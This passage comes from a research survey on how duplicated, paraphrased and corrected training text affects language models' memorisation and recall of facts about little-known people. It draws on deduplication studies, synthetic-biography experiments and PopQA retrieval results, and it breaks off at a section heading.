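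Shared meaning may matter more in larger models than in these, which had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how a model's weights would change from training on each of 1,000 web documents and on altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more alike than the changes from two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the changes from a document and its translation were clearly more alike.

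They also analysed FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, an already deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, documents were closer in meaning to their nearest neighbours than the trend in smaller samples predicted. So larger corpora contain disproportionately many documents that mean nearly the same thing. Larger models are also better at treating such documents as duplicates.

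Kazdan and colleagues measured changes to the weights, not whether the model could repeat a passage or answer a question. If their result extends to facts about people, fifty separately written articles that name Kendal could reinforce one another in a large model almost as copies do. Neither program from Lee and colleagues would remove any of those articles.

### What deduplication cannot reach

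A birthplace takes only a few tokens, far below the 50-token minimum. Lowering the minimum enough to catch it would also delete ordinary phrases throughout the corpus. Shilov and colleagues found that even a 20-token minimum would leave thousands of influential near-duplicates of each heavily copied passage. They warn that cutting so aggressively could also remove a substantial amount of valuable text.

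Independent articles that make the same claim also survive, in their case because neither program counts them as duplicates. If one newspaper wrongly reports that Brandreth resigned over a safety scandal, and thirty others repeat this in their own words, all thirty-one articles stay in the corpus.

Longer training can also undo some of the benefit, because a second pass over a corpus repeats every document. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the share of copied tokens in unprompted output rose after a second pass from 0.19 to 0.26 per cent for the model trained without near-duplicates, and from 0.14 to 0.17 per cent for the one trained without repeated passages. Both shares were still far below the original model's, which fell from 1.93 to 1.57 per cent.

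Deduplication doesn't affect text that appears only once. Small models rarely repeat such text, but Carlini and colleagues expected much larger ones to memorise many passages with only a few copies. Lee and colleagues say that deduplication isn't enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, and that developers should never train on them.

Another safeguard, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any single document can affect the model during training. It would protect the newspaper article about Brandreth's school prize but do little for her biography, because 400 copies can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers need deduplication even when they train with differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues add that training this way is slow and expensive and generally produces worse models.

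### Whether deduplication weakens recall of true facts

Removing the duplicates of Brandreth's biography leaves her job title in only one document, so it becomes a singleton fact like her birthplace. If the copies had helped the model answer questions about her job, that help would be gone.

Lee and colleagues did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication, but they say that some tasks, such as answering questions without looking anything up, require memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues make the same point.

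The evidence that deduplication does no harm comes mainly from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text on average. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication left perplexity about the same or improved it by up to 10 per cent. However, a birthplace or job title is only a few tokens among millions, so a model could lose many facts about little-known people without any visible change in its average perplexity.

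Near-duplicate removal can also delete facts that appear nowhere else. Lee and colleagues found a pair of near-duplicates in Wikipedia that list winners and nominees of the Hum Awards in the same template. One page covers the award for most impactful character and the other covers best actor in a negative role, so removing either could remove the record of who won that award. Similarly, if a professional directory gave each engineer a page with the same wording apart from the name and birthplace, most of the engineers could disappear from the corpus, including some mentioned nowhere else.

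Deleting repeated passages has a different drawback. Lee and colleagues point out that text crediting a source is often repeated across documents, so the program may delete the credit and keep the content. A model could then learn a claim about someone without learning who made it.

On the other hand, removing copies may help a model learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues cite a finding that moderate duplication makes models worse, possibly because memorising the copies uses up a significant part of their capacity. Kazdan and colleagues trained small models on corpora with a limited number of unique documents and found that repetition hurt the larger of these models more. A model trained on a deduplicated corpus could therefore conceivably be worse at recalling Brandreth's job but better at recalling her birthplace. Perplexity can't settle this, so testing it would require asking models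 trained with and without deduplication questions about people, sorted by how many copies and how many independent mentions each fact had.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Large developers still use MinHash, though their settings differ. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, describe how NVIDIA built a corpus of mathematical web pages. They used r = 20 groups of b = 13 numbers, which requires 260 hash values per document where Lee and colleagues used 9,000. They say that this setup targets a similarity of 0.8, but according to the formula it pairs two documents at exactly that level only about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent under Lee and colleagues' settings. (NVIDIA measured similarity over runs of 24 characters instead of five words, so the two scales differ somewhat.)

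Fast methods also miss some near-duplicates that a full comparison would find. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested several on 3 million documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many corpora. About 40 per cent of the documents were near-duplicates. Comparing every pair of documents took five days. The best fast method, a MinHash program from IBM, took two hours and found 92 per cent of the near-duplicates, while the others found between 51 and 82 per cent. Near-duplicates that a program misses stay in the corpus, so the model may train on nearly the same text repeatedly.

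Corpora now grow continuously, so developers also have to compare new documents with everything they have already collected. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. It keeps an index of hash values from earlier releases, compares every new batch with it, and removes any new document that matches an earlier one in at least one group of values. Zyphra can also withdraw a whole dataset from the index later, for example after a legal takedown request.

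This system favours the older document, which matters for claims about people. If Brandreth's agency corrected her biography by inserting the word "former", the system would probably remove the new version as a near-duplicate of the old one, and the corpus would keep the outdated job title.

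## Training experiments with invented people

A person whose biography sits on 400 websites usually appears in many other texts as well, so researchers studying real people have trouble separating the effect of copies from the effect of other mentions. They can avoid this problem by inventing people. A program writes the biographies, drawing names, birthplaces and employers at random from lists, and the researchers decide how many copies of each biography go into the training data and in how many wordings. The model can't have learned about these people from any other text. If the researchers also assign the number of copies at random, people with 256 copies and people with one should differ only in that number.

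### One biography in one wording

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six details: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and work city. A program wrote each person a six-sentence biography of about 73 tokens, choosing every sentence from around 50 stock phrasings, such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms". The details always came in the same order, beginning with the birth date.

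Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach the question format, and tested them with the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the original training data. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

After 540 passes over the corpus, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99 per cent of the time as it read through a biography. It correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the test people. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, where it scored 33 per cent, and it averaged about 5 per cent on the other five details. Some of that is luck, since always answering New York for the work city is right 13.7 per cent of the time. A model with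 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes, with every fine-tuning setting tried.

Training on one text 540 times is close to training once on 540 copies of it, so this experiment is similar to the case of the 400 identical biographies of Brandreth. The result suggests that a model could complete her biography from any point and still fail to answer a question about her correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to the model predicting each token from all the text before it. The text before the employer includes the birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. Those details identify the passage, so the model can lower its training loss by learning that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta, without linking Meta to the person's name. That association doesn't help when a question gives only the name.

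To test this explanation, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. Before the sentence about the employer, the classifier identified the employer about as often as it would by guessing. Immediately before the employer's name, it was right 99.5 per cent of the time.

The birth date was easier to recall because it always came straight after the name. Brandreth's biography opens with her job, so her job title is in the best position. A detail from the last line would be harder to recall.

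### Varied wording and varied order

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies while keeping the model and the training settings the same.

| Biographies in the training data for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
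| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Five arrangements of the same six sentences gave 70 per cent, although every sentence was an exact copy. Shuffling the sentences only once gave a worse result than not shuffling them, presumably because the birth date no longer followed the name and each person still had only one fixed text. When each person had five reworded and reordered biographies, the model linked the details to the name, so the classifier could read nearly every detail from the model's state before the biography had mentioned any of them.

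These results support the argument that separately written articles help a model recall facts, while copies help it repeat text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend that developers use a small model to rewrite rare but important text in several ways before pretraining. This would improve recall of false claims as well as true ones. If a developer rewrote Brandreth's outdated biography in five ways, the resulting model would probably be better at recalling a job she no longer holds.

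### Help from questions and from well-covered people

A model can still learn to recall facts from a biography that appears in only one wording if pretraining also includes questions about other people. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for afterwards. The model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, although each person still had only one biography. With more natural biographies written by Meta's Llama model, the figure was 77.7 per cent.

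Allen-Zhu and Li's training mixture contained four questions for every biography, far more than a web corpus would. They note that only 2 per cent of the tokens used to train Llama came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters that had already had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 invented people, each with a biography that gave details in a fixed order. Mixing biographies with questions beat training in two stages, biographies first and questions second, by more than 38 percentage points. Both methods stored the biographies equally well, so the gap came from retrieval. With mixed training, the model's internal state on reading a question resembled its state on reading the matching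 sentence of the biography. For one detail in Llama, this similarity passed the level that usually went with a correct answer for 76 per cent of people, compared with 20 per cent under two-stage training.

Including people with several biographies each can also help a model recall people who have only one. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, and from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent with the Llama-written biographies. The classifier tests indicated that the model now tied the original people's details more directly to their names, as it did for the added people.

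Extra text had this effect only when it resembled the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies of well-covered people with ordinary English prose, the model's English improved but its recall of biographies stayed poor.

A real pretraining corpus contains many well-covered people, so this result makes it more likely that a model could answer a question about Brandreth's job after all. It is much weaker evidence about her birthplace. The model in these experiments sees even a single biography many times, because it reads its corpus repeatedly. The less-covered people therefore resemble someone with a single text copied across hundreds of websites, rather than someone mentioned once in one newspaper.

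### From guessing to recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a 44-million-parameter model through training to see when recall appears. Each time a person came up, they generated a new biography by choosing from 25 phrasings for each detail and shuffling the sentences. For each person, they held back five phrasings of each detail for testing, so the model could not pass by repeating a sentence it had read about that person.

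The researchers compared the model with a baseline that has the list of possible answers but no information about any individual. Birthplaces, for example, came from a list of 800 cities. The baseline does best by giving each city a probability of 1 in 800, for a penalty of −ln(1/800), or about 6.7. The model can get a lower penalty only if it has learned something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. The model quickly matched a guesser who knows nothing about the individuals, then stayed at that level, sometimes for a long time, before it began to recall facts about each person. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be partly because a model has to see several biographies of one person before it can discover that the details belong to that person.

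During the plateau, the model was forming the connections that carry information from a name to the place where the answer is due. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch while supplying it with a trained model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. The new model's training had no plateau.

They then made some people appear more often than others. The person ranked i appeared with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so α = 0 gives everyone equal coverage and a larger α concentrates coverage on fewer people. With α = 0.7, the thousandth person appears about 1/126 as often as the first. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size.

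Once recall has begun, however, equal coverage works best, because the total amount a model can recall then depends mainly on the people who appear least often in its training data. The best results came from training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why including well-covered people helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. They suspect the effect was larger there because the other people had only one text each.

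### Confident answers about people the model never met

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on people who were absent from its training data. As soon as the model began to recall the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the others, and its penalty for them rose above that of the ignorant guesser. For instance, a model that gives "Liverpool" a probability of 90 per cent and the true city 0.01 per cent has a penalty of about 9.2, compared with 6.7 for the guesser. The ability to produce a birthplace from a familiar name seems to produce one from an unfamiliar name too.

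The model was less confident about strangers than about people it had read about. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) tried to detect this kind of difference. Suslov fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on invented people, then trained a classifier on its internal state to tell whether a question concerned people from the training data, other people or a mixture. The classifier was right for 69.5 to 74.5 per cent of the questions about only one kind and about half of the mixed ones. That is well above chance, but a chatbot that relied on the classifier to decide when to abstain would often be wrong.

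When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model on new people, its recall of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing biographies of the earlier people into the new material reduced the final damage but not the initial drop. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model to add missing facts about Brandreth therefore risks damaging its recall of other people.

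### Rare facts and low-precision training

Developers usually judge a training run by its average loss on held-out text, which, like perplexity, can hide missing facts. Lu and Zhang (2026) demonstrated this in *What the Loss Curve Misses* by comparing training on 4-bit numbers with training on 16-bit ones. The 4-bit method costs less and is spreading among developers, and NVIDIA has already used a 4-bit format to train a 12-billion-parameter model. Lu and Zhang trained small models both ways on text about invented people who appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, each time in a new arrangement of sentences.

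The 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall when the corpus held only biographies, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were a small part of a corpus of web pages. Testing with 16-bit arithmetic reduced these factors to 1.26 and 1.30, so part of the gap came from testing with 4-bit arithmetic. Despite the difference in exposures needed, the two models' average losses differed by only 0.5 and 2 per cent.

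The number of exposures explains most of the discrepancy in the corpus of biographies. Lu and Zhang divided the people equally among nine exposure counts, doubling from 1 to 256. The people seen 256 times therefore supplied about half of all the details in the training stream, while those seen once supplied 1/511. The common facts dominated the average, and both models had learned them, so the models looked alike. The 4-bit model's penalty was 0.67 to 0.85 higher for facts seen one to four times, but at most 0.07 higher for facts seen 32 times or more.

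Improved 4-bit methods also recovered loss faster than facts. Lu and Zhang's adaptation of NVIDIA's published recipe closed 60 per cent of the gap in loss but only 42 per cent of the gap in exposures, and every other remedy they tried showed the same pattern.

The web-text experiment also shows roughly how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact. Lu and Zhang scattered the biographies of 20,000 people through educational web pages to make a corpus of a billion tokens. Their models, with about 43 million parameters, rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. Even with fresh wording each time, models of this size would be far from able to learn a fact mentioned as rarely as Brandreth's birthplace.

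### Inserting biographies into a web corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, applied the same control to larger models and more realistic text. They started from a deduplicated collection of web pages and removed the few documents that matched what they planned to insert. They then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The standard version of each model was trained only on the web text, while the other was trained on the same text with extra documents, including biographies, inserted between the existing ones. They randomly assigned each biography to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In total, the inserted text made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus.

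Most biographies followed one template and gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random identification code. Wei and colleagues chose names, birthplaces and universities to match each person's nationality, so their invented people are more plausible than Allen-Zhu and Li's. They also inserted the openings of real European Court of Human Rights judgments, which describe the applicants.

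They then tested how much the models could reveal about a person, depending on how much the user already knew. They used the following prompts to test for the university of an invented woman called Dora Sloan.

| What the prompt supplies | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Name only | "Dora Sloan is an alumni of" |
| Name and nationality | The same, after a sentence saying she is from the United States |
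| All the earlier details | Every sentence before the university in her biography |
| All the other details | The whole biography with only the university missing |

In some tests the model had to write the answer. In others it rated ten candidate answers, and the one it rated most probable counted as its answer, so random guessing would score 10 per cent. The prompt with all the other details works only in the second kind of test, because the model writes from left to right and can't use sentences that come later.

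With the most informative prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100 per cent correct after 16 copies, for both the invented people and the court records. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. These name-only prompts test recall, whereas the informative ones mostly test repetition.

Still, the model could do more than repeat the copied text. Given a name and nationality and asked to choose among ten candidates, it was nearly perfect on most details of the most copied biographies, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had failed after hundreds of readings of one text. But choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer, and Wei and colleagues' models had also read billions of tokens about other people, which may have helped, as well-covered people did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

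Wei and colleagues also ran a membership inference test that compared the inserted biographies with others they had left out. The table gives the test's AUC (0.5 is chance) for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

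The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on the biographies, stayed near 0.5 on all of them. Because the copies were assigned at random, the rise can't come from whatever makes some texts famous, the problem that Nik Khah found in tests on well-known novels. This test detected almost no trace of a single copy. But when Wei and colleagues inserted general-knowledge questions with their answers, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on those questions.

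### Different details about one person

The models retained some kinds of detail much better than others, even from the same page. When prompts gave only the name and nationality, the models tended to recall details less successfully the later they came in the biography. The same pattern favoured birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

Email addresses were an exception to this pattern. The models could write them in response to every type of prompt. In one test, the largest model picked the right address out of 15 very similar ones for 86 per cent of the most copied biographies. By contrast, when given the name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for biographies that had been copied many times.

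Whether a model could write the identification code, a long random string, depended on the prompt. It wrote the code when the prompt contained the whole preceding biography, but when the prompt contained only the name, it wrote a general remark instead. Someone who tested it only with names would conclude that it had not stored the code. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds on what a model has stored.

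Other answers may not come from memory. Even the standard models often gave the right nationality from the name alone, because names carry information about nationality. A correct nationality, or a birthplace that fits the name, is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers a little-known person.

Wei and colleagues also studied details that a text implies but never states. They inserted chat logs whose speakers had been given personalities, such as a keen dancer who hates country music, but left out the written descriptions. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username 34 per cent of the time for chats with 64 copies. When it had to match a username to a description instead, it did little better than guessing.

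### Paraphrased copies

To compare identical copies with paraphrases directly, Wei and colleagues trained two more models on 100 billion tokens. The training data for these models contained 64 chatbot-written paraphrases of a biography instead of the 64 identical copies used for the earlier models. A program checked that each paraphrase still contained every detail.

When the prompt included all the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model was 100 per cent accurate after training on exact copies and 89 per cent accurate after training on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for the biographies with many versions. Wei and colleagues describe this as a stronger "semantic memory", in contrast to the "verbatim memory" that exact copies create.

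The advantage of paraphrases depended on the size of the model and on the test. The 1-billion-parameter model could not write the answers itself even after training on paraphrases. After training on reworded multiple-choice exam questions with their answers, both models still scored no better than chance on the original questions.

These results are compatible with Shilov and colleagues' finding that shared wording matters far more than shared meaning. Their test measured how well a model predicts one particular passage. A paraphrase of Brandreth's biography does little to make the original wording more predictable, because most of its words come in a different order, but it can still strengthen the link between her name and her job. The drop from 100 to 89 per cent, on the prompt closest to the original text, agrees with their finding, and the gain on name-only prompts concerns something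 they did not measure.

Exact copies of a page mainly help someone get personal information from a model if they already have most of the page. Independent articles and paraphrases help someone who has only a name, and the usual deduplication programs leave these texts in the corpus.

### Larger corpora and earlier insertion

Wei and colleagues put the same biographies, with the same numbers of copies, into both the 100-billion-token and the 500-billion-token corpus. In the larger corpus, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. They call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Olmo 3, which had a larger corpus than its predecessor, memorised less.

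Dilution may also explain why Nik Khah saw no effect of copying below about a thousand copies in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, while the *Hubble* model of that size shows a clear effect at 16. OLMo 2 read about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many, so a thousand copies there correspond to about 125 here. (Nik Khah also tested single sentences, which carry less information than a whole biography.)

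On the same reasoning, Brandreth's 400 copies in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens would have the effect of about seven copies among 100 billion. That would fall between the 4 and 16 copies tested in the experiment, where recall from a name alone is poor. This estimate is rough for at least two reasons. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, as the 8-billion-parameter models did here, and commercial models can be much larger. The calculation also holds the number of copies fixed, but a developer who collects more of the web will usually collect more copies of the biography.

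The timing of a text in training made an even clearer difference. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted documents appeared only during part of training. The finished model had not memorised the documents if they appeared in the first quarter, but if they appeared in the last quarter, it memorised them more than when the copies were spread throughout. In checkpoints saved during training, memorisation rose while copies were still appearing and faded after the last one.

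One suggestion is that developers place sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. They would have to find the sensitive text first, and the model would also forget useful facts in the same documents, such as Brandreth's job.

### Claims that other text contradicts

Everything so far concerns claims that no other training text contradicts. Claims about real people often go out of date or turn out to be false, and a correction may appear on far fewer pages than the original claim.

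Corrections are often missing from training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined public training datasets. One of them, peS2o, contains about 12,200 scientific papers that journals later retracted, and 79 per cent of these don't mention the retraction. EU corrections apply to some passages in a legal dataset, and 95.5 per cent of those the study could check still had the original error.

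The study also tested five models on 59 questions about serious corrected errors, without giving them any documents. When the models committed to one version, they chose the erroneous one 45 per cent of the time. This does not prove that they learned the errors from these datasets. A comparison between a model trained on legal text and its base model, designed to show such a link, found no difference.

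The pretraining objective suggests how repetition affects a model when versions conflict. Suppose the agency corrects Brandreth's biography and 100 of the 400 sites change "is chief engineer" to "is former chief engineer". After the words "Ottilie Brandreth is", the corpus continues with "chief" 300 times and with "former" 100 times. If the model gives "chief" a probability p and "former" 1 − p, its total penalty for predicting this word is −300 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.75. A model that reached this minimum would rate the outdated version three times as likely as the corrected one. Under greedy decoding, it would give the outdated version every time. The calculation covers only the completion of identical text, and a question worded differently could have a different result.

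*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tested how further training affects false claims about capital cities that a model has already learned. The experiment trained false capitals into Qwen, a family of open models, then continued training on text that left out the affected countries. False answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Llama, Gemma and SmolLM2 models also kept the false capitals when further training omitted them. Training on matching true statements suppressed the false answers.

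On this evidence, removing a false claim from later training data is not enough, and the model needs to read the truth. False capitals are easy to correct, however, because the models had probably read the true capital many times in pretraining, whereas a false story about a little-known person may be the only thing a model ever read about that person. The false capitals also persisted, while Wei and colleagues saw forgetting, perhaps because their models went on to read tens of billions of tokens of new text.

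*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closer to claims about people. It uses 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom have a second biography that contradicts the first. To study how a network represents conflicting facts, it compares a model trained on this set with one trained on consistent biographies. Each version of a person's life appears in only one biography, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one version is repeated far more often, as an outdated biography on 300 websites would be.

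Removing a claim from a trained model is difficult too. Wei and colleagues applied three unlearning methods, which are meant to erase chosen material without retraining, to half of their most copied biographies. All three also damaged the model's memory of the other half, which the researchers wanted to keep.

### Invented people and real ones

The invented people differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. In every experiment, each biography states all the details at once, so five biographies mean five statements of every fact. Real articles mention only one or two details. Fifty articles about Brandreth's work on a harbour wall would not teach a model that she was born in Kendal. The invented biographies also follow templates. Wei and colleagues found that training on the inserted biographies made their models better at predicting new biographies of the same form, and this familiarity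 may make templated facts easier to learn than facts scattered through ordinary prose.

Most of the models were tiny by current standards. Allen-Zhu and Li first used models of at most 682 million parameters, although they report similar findings in later work with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Zucchet and colleagues used 44 million parameters in nearly all their experiments. Some effects depend on model size. For example, the gain from paraphrases in the 8-billion-parameter model didn't appear when the smaller one had to write its answers. Such effects could be different again in a commercial model.

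The corpora were small as well. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic set of biographies has about 7 million tokens, which a model can read hundreds of times in training. Even *Hubble*'s 500 billion tokens are a thirtieth of the 15 trillion that Wei and colleagues cite for Llama 3. It is therefore still uncertain how many copies or mentions a commercial model needs to remember a fact about someone, even where the direction of the effect is clear.

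Allen-Zhu and Li, and Zucchet and colleagues, gave every invented person a unique full name, so each name matched only one set of facts. But many real people share a name, and a model trained on text about two engineers called Ottilie Brandreth would have to use the surrounding text to tell which one was born in Kendal.

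## How recall varies with how often a person is mentioned

Researchers have to deal with shared names before they can count how often real people are mentioned. For their long-tail study, Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a document to an entry in a public database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same poet. They ran it on five text collections totaling 2.1 terabytes, including the Pile and C4, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each person or thing, the linker produced a list of the documents that mention it. The co-occurrence count for a pair is the number of documents that appear on both lists.

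### Counting documents that contain both the name and the answer

Kandpal and colleagues took two large sets of trivia questions and ran the linker on each question and its accepted answers. If a question named several people or things, they kept the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. They attributed counts of zero to linking errors and dropped those questions, so their results cover only facts with at least one matching document.

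To check the counts, the researchers sampled 300 questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. A question with a count of 10 may therefore have only about three documents that answer it. Because the counts include copies, the study can't show whether copies or separate articles help recall.

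The researchers tested two model families trained on corpora they had counted: GPT-Neo, trained on the Pile, and BLOOM, a multilingual family trained on ROOTS. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. Most of the questions in one set had between 100 and 100,000 such documents, whereas only one article links Brandreth to Kendal.

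### Whether rare facts only make harder questions

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are harder for reasons unrelated to training. They used questions that five people had each answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, treating four people's answers as correct and scoring the fifth person against them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant pretraining documents, while the models did worst on those. One suggested reason for the people's results is that Wikipedia articles on obscure subjects are shorter and so easier to search. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer, the models' accuracy followed roughly the same pattern as the people's. So the rare questions aren't harder to answer from a text, and the models' difficulty is in recalling the answers.

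The researchers also trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on the whole of C4 and one on a reduced version. To make the reduced version, they sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that matched any of them, about 30 per cent of the corpus. The model trained on the reduced version did much worse than the other on questions for which many documents had been deleted, but the two did about equally badly where only a few had been.

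This is the best evidence from real text that the documents themselves produce the recall. However, the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which may explain a little of the drop. Deleting every document also doesn't show how much a hundredth document adds to the first 99. And since the first model already failed on rare facts, the test doesn't show whether a larger model would have learned something from one or two documents.

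### Why counting the name alone fails

Counting the documents that mention the person would be simpler than counting those that mention both the person and the answer. Kandpal and colleagues tried this, and also tried counting documents by the answer alone. Across all questions, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. Common names tend to appear alongside many other names, so a name count seems to predict accuracy only because it rises with the number of documents that mention both subject and answer.

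The number of times Brandreth's name appears would therefore be a good guide to how well a model could learn her job, but not her birthplace, Kendal, because that fact appears only once in the training data. Counting pages about Kendal doesn't help either, because nearly all of them have nothing to do with her.

### PopQA and page views

Outsiders can't count co-occurrences in the private corpora behind most commercial models. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, made by putting facts from Wikidata, a public database, into templates such as "In what city was [name] born?". Several of its 16 question types are about people (occupation, birthplace, father, mother, religion). The researchers oversampled well-known subjects, because otherwise nearly every question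 would have been about an obscure one.

A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. GPT-3, the strongest model tested, got 35 per cent right, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model got 25 per cent. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. The correlation between correctness and the logarithm of page views was about 0.4 for a GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The correlation was presumably weaker for the small model because it recalled little about anyone.

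Some types of question did not follow this pattern. Models could often name the country a place is in or the sport someone plays, even when the subject was obscure. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to guessing, since a model can sometimes infer nationality from a name, or fall back on the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour. In another question set, the names of some little-known places contained the answer, so a model could give Marseille as the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce without knowing anything about the canton. Occupations, authors and film directors are harder to guess. Accuracy on these was fairly low, and larger models did much better on popular subjects than on obscure ones. A test of nationality alone could therefore overestimate how well models remember obscure people.

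Larger models gained mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15 and 16 per cent right, and a GPT-3 model got 19 per cent.

### Giving the model something to read

Both studies also tested retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave GPT-Neo models the top three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Accuracy improved at every co-occurrence count, and it improved most for rare facts. BM25 was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts.

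Mallen and colleagues added only one Wikipedia paragraph. With it, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat an unaided GPT-3 model on the 4,000 least popular questions. The same help had mixed effects on GPT-3 itself, as the shares of all PopQA questions show:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

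The paragraph supplied by the search program changed 17 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 10 per cent from right to wrong. It contained the right answer in 88 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second. The researchers' examples suggest that the program often found a page about someone else. GPT-3 correctly described Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter until the program supplied a paragraph about a mathematician of the same name.

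Retrieval reduced accuracy mostly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 already remembered. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a page-view threshold for each type of question and used retrieval only for subjects below it. The best version of this method answered 46.5 per cent of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that handled every question the same way.

Retrieval doesn't remove the disadvantage of being little known. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that neural search programs also do worse on rare names, because they work mainly for the common names in their training data. Both 2022 studies also searched only Wikipedia, but a program would have to find one old newspaper article to answer a question about Brandreth's birthplace.

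### Ranking true facts against false ones

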